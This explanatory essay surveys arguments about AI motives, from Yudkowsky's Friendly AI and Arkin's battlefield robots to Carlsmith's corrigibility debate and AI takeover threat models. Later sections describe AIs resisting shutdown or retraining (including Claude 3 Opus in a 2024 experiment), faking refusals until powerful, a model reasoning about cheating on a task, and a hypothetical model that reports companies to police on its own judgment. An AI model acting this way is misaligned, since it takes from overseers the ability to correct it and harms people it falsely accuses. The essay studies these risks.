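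Yudkowsky insists that an AI with no selfish desires would have nothing to suppress, whereas an unselfish person has to resist temptation and may give in one day. He made the same point the year before in an email, *Why would AI want to be friendly?* (Yudkowsky, 2000). Michael Lorrey expected an AI to help people in order to earn its independence, and Yudkowsky replied that Lorrey had not explained where its desire for independence would come from.

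The chapter also discusses why people sincerely overrate themselves. Suppose several members of a tribe want to be chief. One admits that he wants the perks, and gets no support. Another wants the perks but pretends to be the best candidate, and people are good at spotting liars. A third sincerely but wrongly believes that he would serve the tribe far better than anyone else, so he can make grand promises without lying, and he wins. Over many generations, selection would favour people who make this mistake. Yudkowsky thinks an AI would be no more likely to bias its beliefs in favour of itself than in favour of a tadpole in some puddle. If he is right, the absence of this bias could matter more than the absence of greed, since a ruler who wrongly believes that only he can save his country may do more harm than one who only wants a palace.

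Yudkowsky did not think designers should add self-interest to make an AI more human. Other instincts limit a person's selfishness, but an AI whose only goal was its own good would be selfish in the way a bacterium is. He also thought alliances based on mutual advantage were limited. Even an AI that wanted to exterminate people would have a reason to get along with them while they were roughly its equals. Programmers would have to supply any friendship that lasts after it stops being useful.

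### What Yudkowsky kept and what he dropped

The chapter does not argue that AI would be harmless. In a footnote, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that manages a city's traffic and starts running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. The AI does this because it has never considered that running over pedestrians is bad, not because it is a fanatic.

Yudkowsky still holds the view about instincts. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, from the website of his book with Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, rejects the idea that AIs will turn on people because they resent working without pay. It predicts that an AI will be indifferent to humanity and will kill people as a side effect or as a step towards another goal.

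Yudkowsky has lost most of the optimism he had in 2001. He thought then that programmers could share their purposes with an AI so fully that it would help them build safeguards against its own malfunctions, and would look for the true philosophy of friendliness if they had got it wrong. He called the absence of selfishness "the foundation stone upon which Friendly AI is built". He and Soares now expect training to produce an AI that understands what people meant but doesn't care. Its goals would be strange ones that nobody wanted, and they could make it dangerous even if it weren't selfish.

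Language models have also weakened the part he kept. He was probably right that a desire for revenge won't appear in a program from nowhere, but developers now train models on an enormous record of people taking revenge. He allowed for something like this in another footnote, where he wrote that a fairly stupid AI might find the idea of punching back in human literature, or might burst into tears and accuse its attacker of not loving it. Claude's behaviour when researchers steered it towards desperation is closer to that footnote than to the blank young mind described in the rest of the chapter.

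### Dietrich's better successors

The philosopher Eric Dietrich goes much further than Yudkowsky. In *Homo sapiens 2.0*, he argues that people should build machines without humanity's evolved vices and then let humanity die out.

Dietrich thinks evolution has limited how good people can become. He blames it for our preferences for our own relatives, for our own group, and for mating. He says that having a stepfather is the best predictor of whether a child will be abused or killed, and compares this with langur monkeys, whose males kill the previous male's infants when they take over a troop. He traces racism to competition between groups, and rape to selection for mating. He thinks education can't remove these tendencies, but that engineers could build a mind that never had them.

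Dietrich's evidence is weaker than he makes it sound. Having a stepfather may be the best single predictor of abuse even if nearly all stepfathers are harmless, and their example suggests that an evolved preference need not determine what anyone does. As he notes, slavery was once legal in much of the world and is now illegal everywhere. Yet human genes have hardly changed in that time.

He does not think leaving out the vices would be enough. He rejects the view he attributes to Kant, that intelligence would make a machine moral, and says the machine would also need sympathy. He thinks sympathy comes from what he calls the Copernican turn, in which a person realizes that other people have hopes and pains like his own and concludes that, since he matters, they must matter too. A machine that had taken this step could apply it to everyone at once, and would see that slavery was wrong as soon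 as it considered the idea.

Dietrich's argument starts from the premise that one matters oneself, which Yudkowsky's AI lacks. A mind that asks "The welfare of what?" can't reason from its own importance to anyone else's, so it would need some other route to sympathy. Holding the premise isn't enough, since psychopaths care about themselves but don't conclude that others matter too. Dietrich says that drawing this conclusion by itself produces sympathy, but he doesn't explain how.

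In *After the Humans are Gone*, Dietrich suggests that once researchers know what algorithms govern the human mind, they could remove some of the parts responsible for abominable behaviour. But the same part may also do good. The preference for relatives that may make a man cold towards his stepson also makes him get up at night for his own baby.

Even if Dietrich's machines were possible, it would not follow that people should disappear. He says the machines wouldn't kill us, since they would be morally better than we are. But if everyone matters to them, people do too, so the machines would have a reason to want us to stay. They could probably also prevent much of the harm that makes Dietrich want humanity to go.

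### Whether a good mind has to be like ours

In *Robot Ethics*, Blake, Stahl and Fairweather take the opposite view, that an agent's values come from its nature. They argue that if a robot's nature is alien, what is good for it will probably not be good for people. Programmers could insert a command to feel sympathy for humanity, but a machine able to rewrite itself would probably drop the goals that fitted its nature least. They therefore want robots that are social beings like us and that we treat as equals. They admit that this wouldn't guarantee good behaviour.

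Yudkowsky could reply that an AI has no nature apart from the goals its programmers give it, so sympathy would have nothing to conflict with. That may be true of the AI he imagined in 2001, but a language model first learns from human writing. If what it learned there conflicts with its later training, the later training may fail. In that case, the model's underlying nature is already partly human, as Blake and his colleagues wanted, and includes a tendency to hold grudges.

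Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman, in The New Atlantis' *The Problem with ‘Friendly’ Artificial Intelligence* (2011), criticize the hope for a machine that is like us without the flaws. In their example, a child asks a robot babysitter for ice cream. Fat and sugar are bad for him, but so is a diet with too little fat, and he may be very sad. More computing power won't determine how much his health should count against his happiness. They think moral life consists largely of such choices, and that friendly-AI theorists have ignored them.

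This shows that no babysitter can be perfect, but not that the robot would do worse than a teenager, who has the same problem and may also be distracted.

Their other, more serious argument is that a mind can't understand human longings, such as the longing for liberty, unless it has longings of its own. "A being lacking longings very similar to our own," they write, "cannot be our friend." They may be right about friendship, but people can be safe with many things that are not their friends. A guide dog can lead its owner to a polling station without understanding why she wants to vote. Understanding matters more as a machine makes more decisions for people, and a machine that ran the government would need to know why they wanted elections.

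Similarity is not much of a guarantee either. The people who organized history's massacres had longings very like those of their victims.

### Robots in war

War is the most practical test of whether a mind is safer without human motives, because soldiers kill under the influence of fear and anger, and armies want machines that could replace them. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin is convinced that robots could behave better than soldiers in battle, though he does not expect them to behave perfectly.

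His first reason is that a robot has no life to protect. Suppose a car drives towards a checkpoint and does not slow down. Let q be the chance that it carries a bomb, L the loss if it does and the guard waits, and V the loss if the guard kills an innocent driver. Shooting has the lower expected loss when

qL > (1 − q)V, or q > V/(V + L)

If a soldier values his own life and the driver's equally, he should shoot when the chance of a bomb is above 50%. A robot guard worth a hundredth of a life should wait until the chance is above 99%. Fear widens this gap, since a terrified soldier may overestimate the chance of a bomb.

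The advantage depends on what the robot is guarding. If 20 soldiers are asleep behind the checkpoint, L is 20 times V, and the robot should shoot when the chance of a bomb is above about 5%. It has no fear for itself, but it has the same reason to fire as a brave soldier.

Arkin's other reasons are that robots will have better sensors, can combine more information before firing, and need not feel anger. They also need not twist new information to fit what they already believe, a mistake that may have contributed to the *USS Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Finally, robots that served alongside soldiers could report the soldiers' crimes, though they wouldn't need to be armed to do so.

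### The soldiers' survey

Arkin's evidence for how far soldiers fall short is an anonymous survey of 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq, which the US Army's Surgeon General published as *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006). About 10% said they had mistreated civilians, by damaging property or by hitting or kicking someone when it wasn't necessary. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of Marines thought noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% of all respondents would have treated all noncombatants as insurgents. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that 41% of soldiers and 44% of Marines would allow torture to save a comrade.

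According to Arkin, 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines also did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) reports that only 44% of soldiers in the same survey said they would report it, while Arkin's figure implies 55%.

The survey supports Arkin on anger. Soldiers with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels. But anger may not have caused most of the mistreatment. Suppose half the soldiers were very angry and 10% of all soldiers mistreated civilians. The rates would then be about 13% among the angry half and 7% among the rest. Even if anger caused the entire difference, removing it would only lower the overall rate to about 7%. Heavy combat may also explain some of the difference,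 since it makes soldiers angry and gives them more opportunities to do harm.

Soldiers who had lost a member of their team also committed more violations. Their grief came from affection for a comrade, which made them dangerous to Iraqis but probably also made them willing to risk their lives for one another. Revenge might therefore be easier to leave out of a robot, which never had the friendship, than to remove from a person.

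Arkin concludes that it is unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in the horror of battle, even after training. Warner and colleagues, however, found some evidence that training can improve soldiers' conduct. Between December 2007 and January 2008, officers in one division led small-group discussions of 60 to 90 minutes, using clips from films such as *Platoon*. In one brigade, 13.6% of soldiers surveyed before the training said they had damaged property unnecessarily, compared with 5.0% of a different sample surveyed three months afterwards. The share who said they would report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%.

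These are large changes for an hour or so of films and talk, but the study had no untrained group for comparison, and soldiers who had just heard their commanders condemn such behaviour may have been less willing to admit to it. Combat was the strongest predictor of misconduct, so a quieter few months could also have produced part of the drop. Still, the results give a reason to compare Arkin's future robots with well-trained soldiers, not just with the soldiers of 2006.

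### Compassion and the reluctance to kill

In 2012 and again in 2025, Human Rights Watch replied to arguments like Arkin's that compassion and reluctance to kill also protect civilians. A robot that felt no anger would also feel no pity, so if its commander ordered it to clear a village, it would have no reason to let a child run into the trees unless a programmer had thought of the case and given it one.

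Some of Arkin's own evidence supports this reply. He cites S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only 15% of 400 American soldiers interviewed in the Second World War had fired at the enemy, although 80% had had the chance. He also cites a study in which half of the F-86 fighter pilots in Korea never fired their guns. Arkin presents this as a failing of human soldiers. But if the figures are right, many people are reluctant to kill even an armed enemy, and a robot that fired whenever the rules allowed would kill people whom human soldiers would have spared. Historians have questioned how Marshall arrived at his number, so it is weak evidence.

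Robots could also remove the limit on tyranny that Hart described, a ruler's need for some willing servants. Soldiers ordered to shoot at a crowd may see their neighbours in it and refuse. An army of robots would need only a few people to give the orders. Arkin's robots are meant to refuse illegal orders, but a dictator could buy robots without that feature.

Arkin could answer that compassion is already weak in modern war. He notes that pilots in Nevada drop bombs on Afghanistan and Iraq, and that at such a distance they can easily pretend their targets are not people. This fits the finding of Cushman and colleagues that people resist movements that look and feel like an attack. But the example also creates a problem for him, because drone pilots are in no danger and so already have the main advantage of a robot. Since Arkin says that abuses of drones are well documented, removing the fear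 of death has not been enough to make remote killing humane.

*Robots and Respect*, which follows two rounds of this debate, considers a different objection, that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves, however many civilians they spare. It concludes that the philosophical basis for this view is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but strong enough to support a ban. Someone who accepted that conclusion could agree with everything Arkin says about fear and revenge and still oppose autonomous weapons.

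### Weapons in use and the treaty talks

Arkin was making a forecast, and he wrote that his laboratory's first steps were very preliminary. He listed how a machine could tell fighters from civilians among the unsolved problems. A robot that can't do this will make mistakes however calm it is. Testing his forecast would require comparing how many civilians robots and soldiers kill in similar missions, and armies rarely publish the information needed for that comparison.

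A case in Libya shows how little outsiders may learn about a drone attack. In 2021, a United Nations panel reported that weapons including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that could attack without a connection to its operator, had been used against retreating forces in Libya in 2020. The panel did not establish whether the drone had chosen its own targets, or say whether it had killed anyone.

In 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on governments to agree by 2026 on a treaty banning weapons that operate without human control and can't comply with the laws of war. Government experts have been discussing such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose next review conference is due in November 2026. The convention works by consensus, so one government can block a treaty. A ban would also have to define human control, since an officer who has two seconds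 to approve each target may do little more than press a button.

### Which motives do protective work

The wish for revenge is the motive that a designer has the strongest reason to leave out. It can deter attackers, but in a machine a plan to retaliate could provide most of that deterrence, and the machine would stop retaliating when doing so served no purpose. Pleasure in other people's suffering and the tendency to overrate one's own fitness to rule protect hardly anyone.

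Fear for one's own life is harder to judge because it makes soldiers shoot too early but also makes people surrender, avoid fights and respond to threats of punishment. A checkpoint robot doesn't need this fear because its commander can switch it off and a court can punish the commander. If nobody could switch the robot off, its lack of fear would remove one of the few ways to influence it. Removing self-interest would have the same drawback, since self-interest gives an agent a reason to trade as well as to steal.

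A machine without self-interest could still be violent if it thought killing was its duty, just as many human attackers believe they are doing what they ought to do. Sympathy and the aversion to killing can restrain such an agent when its orders or calculations favour an attack. People often feel them only for their own side, which gives a designer good reason to widen them but little reason to leave them out. At the checkpoint with 20 soldiers asleep behind it, a guard who followed the calculation would fire at a car that is 94% likely to be harmless, while a guard who hates killing may wait one more second and see the children in the back.

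## Whether unfamiliar motives become more dangerous as power grows

A guard with poor judgment can kill only the people who come down his road, but a superintelligence with a similar fault could harm everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that present training methods produce strange motives, and that a sufficiently powerful mind with such motives would cause human extinction.

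### The argument from strange drives

In November 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, set out their argument in steps before criticizing it:

1. Anything like present training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high marks during training.
2. The world that such an AI would like best is worthless by human standards.
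3. A superintelligence could take over the world and so get what it likes best.

If all three are true, people who build a superintelligence with present methods will end up with a worthless world.

The evidence for the first step comes mostly from evolution. A squirrel hides nuts because it wants to hide them. Natural selection might in principle have produced a squirrel that understood winter and stored food in order to survive and breed, but a hoarding instinct was much easier to arrive at. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, from the book's website, argues that training arrives at drives in a similar way. Its example is the urge to flatter that models seem to have learned from ratings, since users give the same rating whether a model has helped them or they only think it has.

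A drive like this may work well until its owner gains new options. A taste for sweet things led our ancestors to nutritious food, but now that people can make ice cream, it leads them to eat badly.

*Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution* illustrates the second step with an AI that cares about symmetry. People are fairly symmetrical, but crystals are more so and don't need food. A weak AI with this preference might only decorate its reports with snowflakes. The preference becomes dangerous at the third step, because a superintelligence could rebuild the planet to satisfy it.

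### A goal with one thing missing

Yudkowsky also illustrated the second step with a much smaller mistake. In a 2009 example, repeated in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a superintelligence has every human value except a liking for novelty. It works out the best possible day and gives people that day over and over, forever.

The same mistake would do little harm in a weak AI. Imagine one that plans a woman's year. Her ordinary days are all different, and she would score each of them 6 out of 10. The best day the AI can devise is worth 10 to her the first time, but each repetition is worth only nine tenths as much as the one before. The AI doesn't know about boredom and scores every repetition at 10. If it replaces k of her 365 days with the best day, the two totals for the year are

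AI's score = 10k + 6(365 − k)

her score = 100(1 − 0.9ᵏ) + 6(365 − k)

| Days the AI can replace | AI's score | Her score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,190 | 2,190 |
| 5 | 2,210 | 2,201 |
| 50 | 2,390 | 1,989 |
| 365 | 3,650 | 100 |

An AI that can replace only five days of her year makes it slightly better, and anyone who tested the AI then would conclude that it had the right goal. When it controls the whole year, it destroys about 95% of what she values while its own score reaches the maximum. The two ways of scoring agree fairly well over the options people normally consider, but a more powerful AI can reach options where they don't. Writers on AI call this the fragility of value.

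Some omissions would do no harm. The woman loses so much because novelty and the AI's goal compete for the same days. If the AI's goal had instead left out her liking for the smell of rain, and its plans had no effect on the weather, she would lose nothing. Carlsmith accepts the general worry but has not seen anyone work it out rigorously. He thinks it doesn't apply to some values, such as a wish mainly to prevent suffering, or a concern for how things go by other people's standards. For example, an AI that cared about the woman's own score would stop after about five days.

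Yudkowsky and Soares expect real errors to be much larger than such a near miss. They say that engineers who could give an AI every human value but one could almost surely keep it from acting before they had finished. They also doubt that a slight wish for "free people getting what they want" would help, because an AI could understand those words in so many ways. As illustrations rather than forecasts, they suggest that it might grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction, or that it might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals.

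### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith agrees that present methods are not good enough for building what Yudkowsky calls a sovereign AI, one with goals so good that people can safely let it shape the future without being able to stop it. But he thinks nobody should be trying to build one. Even a sovereign with perfect values would take over the world, since it could do more good that way. He wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, which is roughly what he means by corrigible AI.

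In his account, four things determine whether an AI tries to seize power: how much it wants what power would bring, how much it dislikes the means of getting it, how much it minds failing, and how content it is with the alternative. Let G be what it would gain over the alternative, F what it would lose by failing, I its dislike of the means, and p its chance of success. It tries when

pG − (1 − p)F − I > 0

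If G = 100, F = 50 and I = 20, an AI with a 30% chance of success gets a total of 30 − 35 − 20 = −25 and leaves people in charge. With a 99% chance, the total is 78.5 and it tries to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares think that at least one of an AI's many drives will have no limit, and that this will be enough to make it take over. Carlsmith points out that this assumes taking over would have almost no downside for the AI. That assumption becomes more reasonable as AIs get stronger. When p is close to 1, fear of failure no longer restrains the AI, so it leaves people in charge only if its dislike of seizing power outweighs everything that power could bring.

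He hopes to make that dislike strong by giving the AI something like scruples. An honest person won't tell a lie today even to avoid telling five tomorrow, because she objects to the lie itself and isn't trying to minimize how many she tells. Similarly, an AI that Carlsmith would call corrigible checks whether an action follows its instructions. It shuts down when told to, even though it will then follow no more instructions.

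Carlsmith argues that these motives don't have to match human ones exactly. He imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that produced the same behaviour in training. The second AI may still be honest wherever it matters, just as two people can both be trustworthy while disagreeing about some far-fetched case. He compares this to a program with a slightly odd concept of cats, which can still recognize most pictures of them. But if someone used that concept to search for the most catlike picture possible, the result might not look like a cat.

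In the example of the woman's year, if the AI has to refuse any plan she hasn't approved, a slightly odd idea of approval might make it ask her twice about a dentist's appointment. Its idea of approval would have to be very odd for it to accept a plan that repeats the same Tuesday 365 times.

An AI's behaviour therefore needs to be safe in the situations that the AI actually meets and in which it could do great harm, but it doesn't need to be right in every imaginable one. Some image classifiers, for example, work well enough on ordinary photographs even though they will label a gorilla as a school bus if somebody has doctored the picture, a mistake no human would make.

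Carlsmith also questions how strange present AIs are, given how many human concepts they learn from text. He thinks people alarmed by the bizarre behaviour of Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, should be somewhat reassured that later chatbots mostly haven't behaved that way. He adds that nobody has yet caught an AI reasoning that its favourite world would be worthless to humans and that it should therefore take over. Still, he finds it plausible that AI motives are alien. In a talk in December 2025, Carlsmith, who by then worked at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, read out part of an OpenAI model's reasoning about whether to cheat on a task. The reasoning kept repeating the phrase "they parted illusions", and he said it gave him the impression of an alien mind that might betray you.

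The good behaviour of present models is weaker evidence than Carlsmith suggests. A reader of his essay replied that an AI that only wanted rewards would work well as long as it couldn't escape control, so Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect good behaviour at this stage. The planner that could replace only five days also looked harmless. Carlsmith's logical point still holds, because a strange motive might make an AI behave strangely without making it seize power.

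### The difficulties he concedes

People will want AIs to run companies or cure diseases, so some AIs will have to pursue long-term results. Almost any such result is easier to achieve with more power. An AI that refuses one way of getting power may therefore look for the most similar way it doesn't refuse, which researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbour. Carlsmith notes that this problem would remain even if the AI's scruples matched human ideals perfectly, since it might find a way to take over the world without being dishonest.

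A more intelligent AI is more likely to find a plan for seizing power that it won't refuse, because it can think of more plans. If each plan has a 99% chance of triggering a refusal, and the refusals fail independently, an AI that can think of 10 plans has about a 10% chance of finding one that gets through (1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.10). An AI that can think of 500 has a chance of more than 99%. But an AI that refuses because it sees that every one of the plans would leave people powerless may refuse all 500, while one that has only learned a list of forbidden acts probably won't.

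Developers also cannot solve the problem by making every refusal absolute. An AI that gave infinite weight to never saying anything false might not tell a traveller when the train leaves, because the timetable could be wrong. Carlsmith prefers refusals of limited weight, but a large enough gain can outweigh these. An honest AI might also build a second AI that lies on its behalf, unless it also refuses to do that. And the AI could be faking any of these refusals until it is powerful enough to stop, which worries Carlsmith a great deal.

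In a later essay, Carlsmith allows that some tasks may require motives much closer to human ones. An AI can easily recognize that killing everyone is forbidden, but manipulation is harder to define. A superintelligence that advises a minister has to decide which facts to mention first, and its choice will influence her. To avoid manipulating her in ways she couldn't detect, it may need to understand manipulation much as we do and extend the concept to new cases as we would. He thinks the problem is urgent because researchers will be taking advice from such AIs while still trying to make them safe.

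He suggests that developers limit an AI's opportunities to do harm, which keeps p low, and avoid making it more intelligent at the same time as they give it more power. In his comparison, people could get to know an upload well and then trust it with an important job, but they shouldn't also give it a drug on its first day that raises its intelligence and changes its psychology. Yudkowsky and Soares expect less from such precautions because they think a superintelligence's additional options alone would constantly put it in situations unlike its training.

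### Doubts about corrigible AI

Yudkowsky and Soares also think that corrigibility is a bad fit for a powerful mind. *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”* argues that solving hard problems largely consists of getting round obstacles, and that a programmer's safeguards are obstacles too. Persistence is valuable in an engineer fixing a leaking valve, but an AI that learned the same persistence might treat a person trying to switch it off as another obstacle.

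Their confidence comes partly from years of failing to solve a simple version of the problem. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes an AI that gets a score U₁ for doing its work. Once somebody presses a button, the AI is supposed to care instead about U₂, a score for shutting down cleanly. If it cares only about U₁ before then, it will try to stop people from pressing the button, because shutting down would end its work.

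The problem remains even if a programmer has the AI care from the start about whichever score turns out to apply. If the AI expects 10 from working and 4 from shutting down, it has a reason to keep the button from being pressed. If a setback then lowers what it expects from working to 2, it has a reason to frighten its operator into pressing the button. The programmer could rescale the scores to make them equal, but the next setback would make them unequal again. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares worked on this problem, held workshops for mathematicians, but nobody came up with a really good idea.

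Carlsmith is unimpressed, and joked in his talk that one unsuccessful MIRI workshop was "an important data point". He argues that researchers have concentrated too much on agents that maximize one consistent score over time. An agent that simply rejects any action that interferes with the button doesn't compare 10 with 4. A commenter doubted that training would produce such an agent, since developers mostly reward results, and expected its rule against interfering to be a superficial constraint on a mind that pursued goals.

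The button puzzle shows that several simple designs fail, including some that look sensible at first. It doesn't rule out training a model to refuse dependably, because nobody designed present models to maximize this kind of score. But nobody has proved that a refusal would survive a large increase in intelligence, and Carlsmith doesn't claim to have done so.

Carlsmith hopes instead that people won't have to solve the problem for a superintelligence by themselves, because AIs of intermediate ability, about as obedient as present ones, could do much of the research. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book* replies that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would be clever enough to deceive people, who couldn't tell a correct solution from a trap. Carlsmith's plan works only if there is a range of ability in which AIs can do this research but can't easily take over. If such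 a range exists and developers stay within it for long enough, the strangeness of an AI's motives may not matter much. If AIs pass through it in a few weeks, Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right to be afraid. Carlsmith thinks that relying on a superintelligence with alien drives would be extremely dangerous, and wants researchers to find another option before anyone has to.

### When the motive is moral

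Familiar motives can be dangerous too. In an earlier essay, Carlsmith points out that classical utilitarianism, the view that people should produce as much happiness as possible, would also lead to everyone's death if a follower had enough power. Like Byrnes's machine with only the sympathy reward, a sincere utilitarian could decide, without any hatred, that the atoms in human bodies would produce more happiness in some other form.

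Carlsmith thinks decent people have a quality he calls niceness, which this utilitarian lacks. They give weight to what others want simply because the others want it, and they respect boundaries. He imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who want above all to make paperclips, and who fill their garages with boxes of them. Most of us would think the space was wasted but leave them alone, while a strict utilitarian would want to put the garages to better use.

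Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" tests how far such tolerance should go. Humans meet aliens who eat their own conscious, suffering children, and decide to stop them by force. Carlsmith notes that the humans also look for ways to preserve the aliens' culture. He adds that Yudkowsky gave the humans victims to rescue, and so an excuse for force that they would have lacked if the aliens had merely wasted their planet on paperclips.

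The humans' motive is admirable, but a superintelligence that visited a pig farm could reason exactly as they did. It might be right about the pigs and still do terrible things to the farmers. Respect for boundaries gives the farmers limited protection, because most people who respect boundaries would still intervene to stop someone from torturing a child, and a more sensitive mind might intervene in many more cases. The farmers would also find a conscientious superintelligence no easier to stop than one that wanted paperclips.

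Some of the misbehaviour researchers have found in AIs already looks more like misplaced principle than alien desire. Carlsmith says models that deceived people or resisted shutdown often did so for goals humans can recognize, including helpfulness and harmlessness. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. A model that resists retraining because it thinks the new values would do harm may be right, but it would behave the same way if it were mistaken, and its developer would then be unable to correct it.

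Acting on moral judgment is also riskier for an AI than for one person, because many copies of the AI make the same judgment. Suppose a model checks the accounts of a million companies, one in a thousand of which is guilty of serious fraud, and emails the police whenever it believes it has found a guilty one. If it recognizes 95% of the guilty companies and wrongly suspects 1% of the innocent ones, it correctly reports 950 companies and falsely accuses 9,990, so about 91% of its reports are wrong. A human accountant with the same error rates would check far fewer companies and rarely accuse one, and she could visit the warehouse or ask a colleague first. Someone who knew how the model behaved could also forge documents to make it report a rival.

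In his talk, Carlsmith suggested that an AI could instead act as a conscientious objector. It would tell the company that it won't work on accounts it believes are false, but it wouldn't sabotage those accounts or resist retraining. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher whom Robert Wiblin interviewed, goes further and wants an AI with no values of its own, which defers entirely to its operators and doesn't care whether they shut it down. He fears that even values we approve of would become distorted as an AI improved itself, and would eventually lead it to attempt a violent takeover.

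There is a good reason to have an AI accept correction even when its own conscience objects. People can't yet reliably tell whether its moral judgment is sound, and if it accepts correction they can repair flawed judgment, though they lose some good that an AI with sound judgment would have done by resisting. But this reasoning holds only if the people doing the correcting are reasonably decent. An AI that objects but accepts retraining protects people much better from its own mistakes than from its owner. A dictator whose AI refuses to help him round up his opponents can retrain it until it stops refusing. Under Harms's design he would not need to, because the AI would not refuse in the first place.

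### People with unlimited power

Humans are not corrigible in the way they want AIs to be, since they resist anyone who tries to kill or brainwash them. Carlsmith thinks that making a human, rather than an AI, the all-powerful dictator of the universe would be "a dicey game" too. He observes that the usual theoretical arguments for the fragility of value also apply between people. For example, two friends who have agreed on every decision they have faced may still disagree strongly about what to do with a galaxy.

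They might still do each other less harm than an AI with a value missing. If the woman's brother planned her year, he would use his own tastes. He also gets bored, but more slowly, so each repetition of the best day is worth 99% as much to him as the one before. He would stop after about 50 repetitions, when another would be worth less to him than an ordinary day. Her score would then be about 1,990, roughly 10% below the best possible, compared with about 95% below under the AI that didn't account for boredom.

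That is some reason to prefer a human ruler to an AI with unknown drives, but the brother's mistake is small only because his options are limited. If he could alter her brain so that she never tired of anything, he might do it and believe he was being kind. The niceness Carlsmith describes would restrain him, since he would probably notice that she didn't want it. Some people have very little of this niceness, and they might also have spite and vanity, which an AI could lack. Carlsmith thinks it arguable that some current AI characters are closer to certain human ideals of virtue than many humans are.

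If a decent person's mind were uploaded to a computer, she would start out nice, and people could get to know her before trusting her with anything. But unlimited power would remove the conditions under which they had known her. She could think faster than anyone who might object, and she could edit out her own guilt without anyone being able to make her reverse the edit. People could therefore infer little about what she would do, even from a blameless record.

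Carlsmith says that many people expect a balance of power to reduce these dangers, though he hasn't yet seen a strong explanation of why it would. The example of the brother and sister suggests a partial explanation. If he needs her agreement before he plans each week, she can refuse the best day as soon as she is tired of it. He can learn this from her refusal without understanding boredom as she feels it.
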